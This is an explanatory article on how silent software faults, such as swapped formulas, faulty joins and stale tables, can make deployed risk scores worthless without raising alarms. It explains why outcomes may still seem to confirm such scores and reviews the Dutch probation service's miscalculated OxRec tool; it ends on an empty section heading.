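# Silent software faults in deployed prediction systems

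## How a software fault can make predictions worthless without stopping them

Prediction systems give each case a score that estimates how likely an event is, such as a patient returning to hospital, a borrower defaulting, or a child coming to harm. Staff rarely have time to examine every case, so they use the scores to decide where to look first. The software that turns stored data into scores contains mistakes. When a mistake stops the program, somebody repairs it, but some mistakes change the scores while the program keeps running.

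*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), a study of errors in the machine-learning toolkits Keras and TensorFlow, defines a silent bug as one that makes a model compute or behave wrongly "without apparent symptoms like crash, hang, or an error message". More broadly, a silent fault is any software error, in the model or in the systems around it, that raises no alarm and leaves the output looking normal. In the extreme case, the score no longer has any relation to the case being scored. Most faults on record, including those behind risk scores that stayed wrong for years, distort the scores but leave some information about the case.

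### From the record to the screen

A prediction pipeline is the chain of steps from stored data to displayed score. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich warns newcomers that most of their problems will be engineering problems and tells them to make the pipeline solid first.

The chain of steps behind a prediction can be long, as it was for a score at University of Michigan Health. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that estimates each inpatient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. Clinical staff enter data in the electronic health record. A nightly job copies most of it to a second database, and another job copies it to a research warehouse, where it arrives between a day and a week after entry. That is too slow for a daily score, so the team built faster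 tables for current medicines, vital signs and ward locations, with a delay of under eight hours, and still took older history from the warehouse. Code then turned each patient's day into 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. The model multiplied the inputs by learned weights, added the results and converted the total into a probability. A threshold separated high scores from the rest. In normal use a clinician would then see the score, but the Michigan team did not show the scores to clinicians while measuring how good they were.

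A much smaller model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a hospital predicts readmission from a patient's age in years, her admissions in the past year and the number of medicines she takes:

log-odds = −4 + 0.03 × age + 0.6 × admissions + 0.1 × medicines

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For a 70-year-old woman with two admissions and five medicines, the log-odds are −0.2, which is a probability of 45%. If the hospital follows up every patient at 25% or above, it will follow her up.

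### Why the program keeps running

A program usually stops when it meets an instruction it cannot carry out, such as opening a missing file, dividing by zero, or doing arithmetic on a letter. A trained model contains few such instructions. The formula above multiplies and adds, and its last line converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. A decision tree compares each input with a cut-off and sends the case left or right, treating a zero that stands for "unknown" the same as a real zero. A check that the output is a valid probability will therefore pass even when the input is wrong.

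*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can catch every silent bug, because the correct result depends on the operation, the input and the context. Risk scores are especially hard to check. Recomputing a score independently takes deliberate work, and comparing it with a single outcome settles very little, since a patient with a true 45% risk of hospital admission is still more likely than not to stay out of hospital. In many systems, outcomes also arrive late or for only a few cases, as *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) points out.

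Technical monitoring checks whether the system is running. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run large language models, calls a failure "silent" if the service returns the web's standard success code and passes every standard health check while the task itself goes wrong. With such a fault, a prediction system's server stays up and its replies arrive on time, with a number in the expected field.

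Code review can miss such a fault because it may lie in how two pieces of code interact, even when each looks correct on its own. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces four errors in software that grades AI agents on benchmarks. Each error arose from a decision that was sensible within one component but caused trouble where that component met others written by different people. Only recomputing the scores from lower-level records exposed the errors. Research benchmarks differ from hospital systems, but the work in the Michigan pipeline is similarly divided among a record system, laboratory feed, warehouse and custom tables.

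### Ten thousand cases

An invented example illustrates the measures needed to describe how bad a fault is. An agency scores 10,000 cases, and the event it wants to predict will happen in 1,000 of them. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is 10%. Staff can handle only 1,000 cases, so they act on the 1,000 with the highest scores, called the flagged cases. With a working model, 400 of the flagged cases are true cases, meaning that the event will happen in them. That is four times the 100 expected from the base rate, but 600 true cases still go unflagged.

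Now a fault shuffles the scores, so that each case carries a score that the pipeline computed correctly for some other case. The table still holds the same 10,000 numbers, so their maximum, minimum, average and distribution chart are unchanged, and staff still receive 1,000 flags. But the flagged cases are now a random draw, which would contain about 100 true cases. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 9, where the second 0.9 allows for drawing from a finite pool, so about 95% of shuffles would leave between 82 and 118 true cases among the flags.

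The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking across all cases and needs no cut-off. Pairing each of the 1,000 event cases with each of the 9,000 others makes nine million pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the event case has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The working model's AUC is about 0.81 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width (on the log-odds scale, for example). This assumption is needed because the figure of 400 does not determine the AUC by itself. After the shuffle, the AUC is 0.5.

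Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and shuffled scores can appear to have it. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes several grades. Mean calibration compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. If the working model passed that test, the shuffled scores pass it too, because shuffling changes neither figure. A stricter test checks whether, among cases with a predicted risk of, say, 40%, 40 in 100 have the event; after a shuffle, about 10 in 100 do. The calibration slope should be 1, and it falls below 1 when high scores are too high and low scores too low. Shuffling reduces it to about 0.

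A model can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two British heart-disease models on two million patients. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Yet at a 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206, because NICE Framingham overestimated risk. Its scores could still help staff distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, which shuffled scores cannot do even though they are right on average.

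Predictions can then be called "effectively random" when the AUC is indistinguishable from 0.5 and flagged cases have the event no more often than the base rate. A fault can also remove only part of the system's benefit. If it shuffled the scores of a random half of the cases among themselves, staff would find about 250 true cases among their flags and the AUC would be about 0.66. The system would lose half its benefit over chance but would still have some value.

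### From mild distortion to pure chance

The 70-year-old patient shows what the common faults do to a single score.

| Fault | What reaches the model | Score on screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 years, 2 admissions, 5 medicines | 45% |
| Admissions table no longer updated | 1 admission; the latest is absent | 31% |
| Missing admissions read as zero | 0 admissions | 20% |
| Age arrives in decades | 7 instead of 70 | 11% |
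| Weights for admissions and medicines swapped | Correct inputs | 79% |
| Faulty join | Nothing wrong, but the screen shows the score of a 40-year-old with no admissions and 1 medicine | 6% |

Any of these numbers could be a real patient's score. Staff depend on the order of the cases, so the size of the error in one case is a poor guide to how serious the fault is. If everyone's age arrives in decades instead of years, the model in effect ignores age and ranks patients by admissions and medicines, which is worse than before but still much better than chance. With a fixed 25% cut-off, fewer patients would be flagged, and somebody might ask why. If staff instead take the 1,000 patients with the highest scores, the number flagged stays the same and gives no sign of the fault.

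A table that is no longer updated usually does the least harm, because old data still describe the right case at an earlier date. Zinkevich reports that Google Play once relied on a table that was six months out of date, and that refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. Performance decays gradually in such cases, which is part of why the fault lasts. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) draws on a journal of defects in its own research pipeline to conclude that a stale file passes every check that tests only whether the pipeline ran.

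When a model reads missing values as zeros, its predictions can be slightly or badly wrong, depending on the input's weight. Zinkevich gives the example of an input that is present in 90% of cases and suddenly in only 60%. The model would then misjudge another 30 cases in every 100. The zero can also originate outside the database. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) had found a corrupted fill-in value, the number that the pipeline substitutes when an input is absent.

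Missing data can make a risk score nearly worthless even when the software works correctly. *Risk scores built on diagnosis codes alone stopped predicting death* (Talby, 2026) describes a study of 1,596 veterans in which Daskivich and colleagues computed the Charlson score, a points total for serious illnesses, from two sources. When they used clinicians' notes, ten-year mortality rose from 41% at zero points to 57% at one, 64% at two and 83% at three or more. When they used the problem list, the running list of diagnoses in the electronic record, the corresponding figures were 55%, 64%, 62% and 58%, which is close to random. The formula counted a diagnosis missing from the list as an illness the patient did not have. Talby's account is second-hand, and the cause was a gap in record-keeping, but a bug that blanked the same fields would have the same effect.

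A change in units or codes can do as much damage in a day. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that replaced its record system in 2008. The change moved heart rate from item 211 to item 220045. A model with weights for item 211 then receives no heart rate, and the pipeline fills in the missing value. When a model that predicted death in intensive care was tested on later years, its AUC fell by up to 0.29. The loss shrank to 0.06 when clinical experts grouped old and new codes under shared concepts. A fall of 0.29 from the 0.81 in the invented example would leave 0.52, which is nearly chance. Retraining each year on all earlier data did not quickly restore most of the models' performance. The grouping also merged different ways of measuring the same thing, so the change in codes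 may not explain the entire difference. The test used stored data and did not affect any patient's care.

The damage from swapped formulas or coefficients depends on which ones are swapped. Swapping two similar weights can leave the ranking almost unchanged. Reversing the sign of the whole score makes predictions worse than chance. With the bell curves assumed earlier, only about 7 of the 1,000 flags would be true cases. Weights can also change without anyone editing them. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* describes a Keras bug in which saving and reloading a model altered its weights, significantly reducing accuracy without producing an error message. One of the interviewed engineers recalled a code change that swapped two variables. Training accuracy was high, so the reviewer who caught the mistake did so more or less by luck.

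Only the faulty join inherently reduces predictions to pure chance. A join combines two tables by matching a shared key, such as a patient number. If the code pairs rows by position instead, and one table is sorted differently, each person receives a real score that belongs to someone else. The inputs, the model's weights and the distribution of scores are all still correct. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026), an audit of methods that rank the likely causes of breakdowns in large software systems, describes a similar fault. After a change in a supporting library, one method returned the columns of the input file in their original order on every case the auditors tried. It raised no error, and the benchmark graded it like any other method. A fixed order is not quite random, since it does well whenever the true cause happens to be near the top, but it contains no information about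 the case.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) warns that when a company retrains its model on recent data, a day of corrupted data also harms the models trained on it. Performance can then drop a second time once the data are corrected, because the new model has adapted to the fault.

### Poor models and changed conditions

Software can run exactly as intended and still predict poorly, so a bad score does not prove there is a bug. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* attributes the failure of a beach-safety tool in Toronto to a lack of evaluation, since city officials never checked how the deployed model performed over the summer. A sound model can also start predicting poorly when conditions change. In spring 2020, according to New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives*, a hospital algorithm flagged more than twice as many patients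 as before, because COVID had changed who was coming in. The inputs described those patients correctly, but the old link between inputs and illness no longer held.

Running the same cases through a second, trustworthy pipeline separates these explanations. If the scores change, the software or its data feed is at fault. If they stay the same and remain poor, the problem is the model or the conditions it is used in. Ötles and colleagues did roughly this in Michigan. Their model had an AUC of 0.778 on warehouse data for 2019–20 and 0.767 live in 2020–21. When they extracted the 2020–21 data again through the slower warehouse route, the AUC was 0.783. The model's ranking of cases had therefore not worsened over the year. The AUC was 0.016 lower with the live pipeline than with the warehouse data for the same year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance variation.

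The loss was small even though 77% of the 8,070 inputs differed between the two routes at least once. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9 and differed by more than 0.5 in 46 of 26,864 hospital stays, mostly where the live pipeline had failed to run for days. Google's teaching material uses the term "training-serving skew" for a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. Ordinary record-keeping, rather than a bug, caused part of the skew in Michigan, because staff keep completing and correcting records after the day's score has gone out.

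## Theory: why outcomes can seem to confirm a random score

After a fault has shuffled an agency's scores, the outcomes staff see in flagged cases often do not reveal it. A random score still flags some true cases, and acting on a flag can change the outcome or create the record that later counts as the outcome. The invented agency with 10,000 cases, 1,000 events and 1,000 flags shows how large these effects can be. The published theory concerns biased or harmful predictors, not shuffled ones, so applying it to a software fault is an inference.

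### Hits at the base rate

Suppose first that nothing staff do affects whether the event happens. A caseworker who handles 20 flagged cases then sees about eight events with the working model and about two with shuffled scores. Even with shuffled scores, the chance of seeing at least one event is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. When an event happens, the flag and the outcome agree, and nothing in the case shows that the flag was random. One such case may be enough to convince a user inclined to find meaning in noise that the score works.

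The effect depends heavily on the base rate. If the event occurs in 30% of all cases, almost every caseworker with 20 random flags sees at least one hit. If it occurs in only 1%, 82% of caseworkers see none.

A flagged case that passes without an event is also weak evidence of the fault. Six in ten flagged cases pass without an event under the working model and nine in ten under shuffled scores, so one such case is only 1.5 times as likely with the fault as without it. A count over many cases gives stronger evidence. Two events in 20 flagged cases are about 90 times as likely under shuffled scores as under the working model. But a caseworker can use this evidence only if she keeps a tally and knows that the hit rate should be 40%.

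Some outcomes also take years to arrive. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within 730 days of the call. If the invented agency used that outcome and handled its 10,000 cases in a year, it would flag another 2,000 cases before it had complete results for today's.

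### Help that prevents the event

Now suppose the agency's help prevents three-quarters of the events in the cases it reaches. The AUC figures again assume bell curves of equal width for the working model.

| After the agency has acted | Working model | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 1,000 flagged cases | 100 (10%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| Events among the 9,000 others | 600 (6.7%) | 900 (10%) |
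| All events | 700 | 925 |
| AUC over all 10,000 cases | 0.72 | 0.46 |

In both columns, the flagged cases have an average predicted risk of about 40%, but far fewer of them have the event. Staff can read either result as successful prevention, and the broken system looks better. Comparing flagged cases with the rest is even more misleading. With the working model, flagged cases still have the event more often than the others, which could be mistaken for evidence that the help is useless. Under the fault, they have it only a quarter as often as the others. The additional harm falls on unflagged people, whom the staff never meet.

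Even the overall total can mislead. An agency that has seen 700 events a year should notice a jump to 925. But if the fault has been present since the system's first day, the agency can compare 925 only with the 1,000 events that occurred when nobody received help, so it looks like a modest improvement.

The table's last row shows why a falling AUC is hard to interpret. Successful help prevents events among the highest-ranked people, so the working model's AUC drops from 0.81 to 0.72 although nothing is wrong with it. An AUC of 0.46 is stronger evidence of a fault, since a useful score would rarely fall below 0.5 in this setting, but the agency can calculate it only if it knows the outcomes of the 9,000 people it did not help.

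Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved a related result about calibration. When doctors begin to base treatment decisions on a model that was calibrated on past patients, it stays calibrated only if those decisions do not change, or change only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A useful model must therefore become miscalibrated, and staff who know this can plausibly attribute miscalibration to the model's usefulness when a software fault is the cause.

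### Predictions that bring about their own outcomes

An action based on a prediction can also make the predicted outcome more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant more because it thinks she may default, and the higher charge makes her more likely to default. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

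Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population of ordinary machine learning with one that responds to the model. If the bank deploys a model with parameters θ, its customers' data follow a distribution D(θ), and the model's performative risk is its average error on that distribution. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data produced by its own deployment, so retraining on those data returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the error changes. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, it alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1 because the population always does the opposite.

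A second example of theirs, a biased coin, can be adapted to a worthless score. Each person has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θX. The event then happens with

probability = 1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the feature's real connection with the event and ε is the strength of people's response to the score. Perdomo and colleagues take μ to be positive. Set it to zero, so that X predicts nothing by itself, and let ε be 0.4 and θ be 0.5. The model now calls the event certain for one group and impossible for the other. Because people respond, it happens to 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. If the groups are the same size, a score that had no information about anyone has an AUC of 0.7.

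Retraining on everyone's outcomes would undo this. The new model would predict 70% and 30% for the two groups. Those milder predictions would produce outcome rates of 58% and 42%, and after a few more rounds of retraining both groups would be back near 50%. Without retraining, the AUC stays at 0.7.

But self-fulfilment has to be very strong to hide a complete shuffle. At the invented agency, acting on a flag would have to quadruple a person's risk for randomly flagged cases to reach the working model's 40% event rate. Doubling the risk would produce a 20% rate, which is still twice the rate among unflagged cases and might satisfy someone who did not know what to expect.

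Withholding help can have the same effect, and van Amsterdam and colleagues treat this case most fully. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the dying cancer patients with the longest predicted survival, to spare the others its side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner than before, which raises the model's AUC.

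The proof covers a deliberately simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and a past in which doctors treated either everybody or nobody. It shows that if the treatment helps patients both with and without the feature, and doctors now give it only to those with a good prognosis, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. If everyone received the treatment before, patients who lose it are worse off. The result does not depend on how good the model was, so it applies even to a random score. Suppose that 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones survive, and that doctors use a random score to choose which half of the patients lose the treatment. Overall survival falls from 60% to 50%, while the score's AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

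When doctors instead start treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, a beneficial model's AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might then withdraw a policy that was saving lives. They leave continuous scores and more varied treatment histories to later work.

Economists debated such effects long before machine learning. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern held that an authoritative economic forecast necessarily makes itself wrong by changing what people do. Later scholars replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions are always possible, however they influence events, but added that they are often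 undesirable. Good agreement between scores and later outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the scores helped anyone.

### Inspections that produce the record

In many systems the recorded outcome is something a person finds by looking, such as a tax irregularity, a safety violation or a drug offence. Suppose inspectors record a finding in 30% of the cases they examine, whichever cases those are. If the agency examines 1,000 cases, it records 300 findings whether it selects the cases with the working model, with shuffled scores or without a model.

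If the database then stores "no finding" for the 9,000 cases that nobody examined, the shuffled scores appear highly accurate. All 300 recorded findings are among the top 1,000 scores, compared with only 700 of the 9,700 cases without a recorded finding. The AUC calculated from these records is 0.96.

This result depends on the assumption of a constant 30%. If inspectors instead find something in 90% of true cases and 20% of the others, the hit rate is 48% with the working model and 27% after the shuffle, so a manager tracking the hit rate would see it fall by almost half.

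Predictive policing, in which software uses past incidents to tell police where to patrol, is the best-studied example. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a synthetic copy of the city's population. Police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by the company PredPol on the police records for each day of 2011. Police following its predictions would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

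They also simulated what happens if patrols find more crime where they go. Each time the algorithm picked an area, they added 20% to the crimes observed there and used the larger figure in the next day's calculation. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest widened. They assumed the 20% increase, and they also assumed that a national survey was accurate for one city.

The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not examine predictions that PredPol had supplied to police. The company told critics that its algorithm uses no data on race, but that does not answer Lum and Isaac, because the bias they describe comes from where police made their records. Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not from arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human-rights data group HRDAG, that the Oakland data were a version of the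 police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified language.

Lum and Isaac showed the loop in a simulation. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained it mathematically with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, each with its own colour. Every morning he draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of that colour. The model assumes that he discovers crime at its true rate, keeps only a count, and learns nothing about the area he did not visit.

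If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of visits to each settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution set by the starting number of balls of each colour. With one of each, every split between the areas is equally likely. Ensign and colleagues used 609 and 379 past incidents as starting counts for Oakland's two busiest areas. With those counts, the first area would keep receiving about 62% of visits even if crime were equally common in both. Every new incident would seem to support the allocation, because the officer finds crimes in proportion to his visits.

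If one area's crime rate is even slightly higher, the proportion of visits to that area tends to 1, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the rates are 10% and 11%, and a software fault swapped the starting counts, so that the 11% area began with 379 balls and the 10% area with 609. By a rough calculation from the average growth of each colour, the officer would have to record about 140,000 incidents before the two counts were equal. In practice, his records would support the wrong ranking throughout.

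Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can call the police from an area that no officer visited. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the error entirely, but in this example they come close. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's discoveries, the formula sends 46.4% of visits to the quieter area instead of the correct 47.6%. The runaway result therefore depends on police discoveries making up most or all of the data. It also requires the same area to keep its advantage. If a fault reshuffled the areas every night, the officer would visit both equally often, and his records would reflect the true rates.

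Ensign and colleagues propose a correction based on the same reasoning. If police go to an area 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the incidents they discover there. In simulations of PredPol on the Oakland data, the uncorrected predictions fluctuated wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the true ratio, though with considerable noise. They warn that the correction might not work if discovery and reporting rates do not follow the true crime rates.

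### Outcomes that nobody sees

People on whom nobody acted often have no outcome to record. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In bail decisions, a defendant can miss a court date or commit a new offence only if the judge releases him. The judge also sees things that are not in the data, such as how the defendant behaves in court, so the people she releases may differ from those she detains even when their files look the same.

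The invented agency might have outcomes only for the 1,000 flagged cases. Its managers could still calculate the hit rate (40% with the working model, 10% with the fault), but not the number of missed events (600 and 900, respectively). The AUC would also be much less able to reveal the fault. Among the flagged cases, it is about 0.65 for the working model, because those cases already resemble one another, and 0.5 for shuffled scores.

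Lakkaraju and colleagues devised a test called contraction, which requires cases to reach judges more or less at random and some judges to be more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of her 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail, while a stricter judge releases 80 of his 100, of whom 12 fail. Contraction removes the ten defendants with the highest scores from the lenient judge's 90 and counts the failures among the remaining 80, whose outcomes are all known. A random score would remove two failures on average and leave 16, which is worse than the stricter judge's 12. The test would therefore expose a shuffled score without guessing how detained defendants would have behaved. It cannot evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

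Statistical corrections also need assumptions. One common method gives extra weight to cases whose outcomes were recorded despite a low chance of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues object that some cases have no chance of a recorded outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, and no weighting can recover what they would have done if released. The researchers proposed treating such cases as if the experts' unanimous judgement were the outcome. When they altered the Allegheny data so that experts were confidently right about the calls they screened out, a model trained only on recorded outcomes did badly on those calls, and this could not be detected from the recorded outcomes alone. The proposal fails if the experts agree because they share a prejudice, a problem the researchers left for later study.

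Other researchers calculate a range rather than a single answer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues with an example from lending. The uncertainty comes from applicants whom a loan officer refused and the algorithm would have accepted, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. One end of the range assumes that all of them would have defaulted, and the other assumes that none would have. If officers refuse 30% of applicants and a random score would accept 70%, this group makes up 21% of all applicants, and the range may be too wide to show that the score is worthless. A randomised comparison of officers with and without the score avoids this problem, because researchers can calculate the difference in error costs from recorded outcomes alone.

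Retraining can make the problem of selective labels worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with the example of a lender whose applicants would all repay. A feature unrelated to repayment divides the applicants into a group of 10% and a group of 90%. The lender starts with a model that slightly favours the smaller group and accepts only its members. All of them repay, so retraining on accepted applicants makes the model favour that group as strongly as its settings allow. The lender turns away the other 90%, who would also have repaid. The convergence proof by Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the lender sees every applicant's outcome, but here it sees only a tenth of them. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest training on worst-case assumptions about refused applicants, which limits how far the model can drift. In their lending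 simulations, the results came close to those from training with complete outcomes.

### Where a random score would show itself quickly

All these effects require particular conditions that many prediction systems do not meet. For example, an email filter classifies messages that the user can read immediately, and putting a message in the junk folder does not make it junk. If half of incoming mail is junk and the filter's scores are shuffled, about half of the messages in the junk folder will be legitimate, and users will complain the same day.

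Outcomes also reveal the fault when the event is rare and the working model was good at predicting it. With a base rate of 1% and a normal hit rate of 40%, shuffling the scores cuts the hits in 100 flagged cases from 40 to about one. Staff who examine the cases themselves may notice the fault without outcome data, for example if healthy 30-year-olds begin to appear at the top of a list of likely readmissions. Where help prevents events, withholding it from a small random share of flagged cases would show whether the scores still work. With a base rate of 10%, the event would occur in about 40% of those unhelped cases under the working model, but only 10% under shuffled scores.

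Partial faults are harder to detect. If only half of the scores are shuffled, the hit rate before any action falls from 40% to 25%, so a caseworker with 20 flagged cases can expect five events instead of eight. Even with a sound model, she would see five or fewer about one time in eight.

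## Official investigations of risk scores that were wrong for years

The Dutch probation service used a partly wrong risk score for about seven years. Its staff advise prosecutors, judges and prisons on people suspected or convicted of crimes, and since 2018 they have used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, to predict whether a person will offend again. In 2025 the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, which supervises the Dutch justice system, examined the software and found that it had never calculated the prediction correctly. This was the Inspectie's first investigation of algorithms, and it published the details in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, dated January 2026.

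### How OxRec scores a person

A probation officer first gathers information about nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, money, addiction and attitude. She then enters 13 characteristics into OxRec, including age, sex, length of detention, earlier violence, income, a neighbourhood score, and alcohol and drug misuse. The tool returns the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. It also gives a risk category. For general reoffending, below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%. The software copies the percentage and the category into the officer's report, and she then adds her own final judgement. In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year.

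Researchers at the University of Oxford built the tool in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used Cox regression, which estimates how much each characteristic speeds up or slows down reoffending. Each characteristic adds a fixed number, its coefficient, to a person's total. In the formula for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A standard Cox model turns the total into a probability like this:

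risk = 1 − S^(e^total)

Here S is the share of people with a total of zero who get through the period without reoffending.

Before the launch, the probation service asked the developers to test OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, so OxRec would have been a modest predictor even without programming errors. The tool also greatly overestimated Dutch reoffending, so the developers scaled all predictions down by a constant factor and kept the Swedish coefficients.

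### Three mistakes in the code

OxRec has one formula for people who have been detained and another for people who have not. The probation service's software swapped them. The formula for detained people gives higher risks, so the software overestimated the risk for people who had never been detained and underestimated it for people who had.

The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. For them, this error cancelled out the swap, so the software used the right formula.

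| Person | Formula needed | Formula used, 2018–2025 | Formula used if only the swap is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never detained | Non-detained | Detained (too high) | Non-detained (right) |
| Detained under six months | Detained | Detained (right) | Non-detained (too low) |
| Detained six months or longer | Detained | Non-detained (too low) | Detained (right) |

The last column matters because the probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's response to the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The letter mentions a few other adjustments without naming them. Unless the six-month rule was among them, the repair would have given people with short detentions wrong scores that they had not had before.

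The remaining mistake was a wrong number in the formula for general reoffending. Drug misuse should add 0.571 to a person's total, but the software added 0.512. In the standard Cox formula, this lowers a drug user's risk by about two percentage points at most. Near a cut-off, that can change the person's category, for example from high to medium when a correct risk of 51% becomes 49%.

The inspectors traced all three mistakes through the program code, functional design and version history, and concluded that the tool had contained them since it went into use.

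### What the 21% measures

To estimate how many scores were wrong, the inspectorate calculated each score twice, once with the published formulas and once with the formulas as the probation service had programmed them. It counted an error whenever the results differed.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
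| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Risk underestimated, with or without a change of category | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | Over 15 points | About 5 points |

The report's summary says that about 21% of "cases" would have fallen into a different category for general reoffending. According to Appendix B, these cases were computer-generated combinations of answers rather than real people. The inspectors generated every possible combination, more than 2.9 million, and gave each the same weight. Half of the combinations therefore describe women, and a fifth describe people with a negative income, because that is one of five possible answers to the income question. Nobody has published the share of real people whose category was wrong, and it could be well above or below 21%. Multiplying 21%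 by 43,500 reports a year would therefore not give a valid estimate of how many were affected.

The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. Three of OxRec's four options for length of detention are six months or longer. If the inspectors' combinations gave the four options equal weight, the swap would have lowered the estimated risk in three-quarters of them. The tool underestimated general reoffending in 75% of the combinations, but the match may be partly a coincidence, since other errors also contributed. If most of the service's real clients had never been detained, overestimates could have been more common than underestimates among them.

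The 21% also includes the effect of design decisions. The Dutch version left out migration background and severe mental illness, which the original OxRec used.

The service dropped migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity, contrary to the constitution. It instead gave everyone 30.75% of the coefficient, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. That can work for the average of a whole population, but it changes the score of every individual.

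Severe mental illness, such as psychosis, was missing from the Dutch test data, so the tool assumes that nobody has it. Officers cannot enter it even when they know about it, and people who have such an illness receive scores that are too low. If the inspectors varied this characteristic like the others, half of their combinations describe someone with a severe mental illness, which would greatly exaggerate its effect on the total.

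The report gives no figure for the coding mistakes alone, but they probably caused much of the error. The inspectors attribute the smaller errors for violent reoffending to the smaller gap between the detained and non-detained formulas, which implies that swapping the formulas caused the larger errors for general reoffending. But part of the 21% comes from comparing the scores with a version that included migration background, which the service could not lawfully have used. The inspectorate says the right way to remove a characteristic is to retrain the model without it, which would have changed all the other coefficients too.

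Many readers oversimplified the 21% figure. The report's summary gives it right after the three coding mistakes, and the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told parliament that the implementation mistakes had caused it. News coverage rounded it up to almost a quarter of calculations.

The comparison also does not account for differences between the Dutch definitions and those used to build the model, which affect 11 of the 13 characteristics. In the Swedish data, for example, a person counted as employed if paid for at least four hours of work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children. The simulation took the answers as given, so it measured only how far the scores were from the intended ones and could not show how accurate the intended scores were.

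### How far the scores were from random

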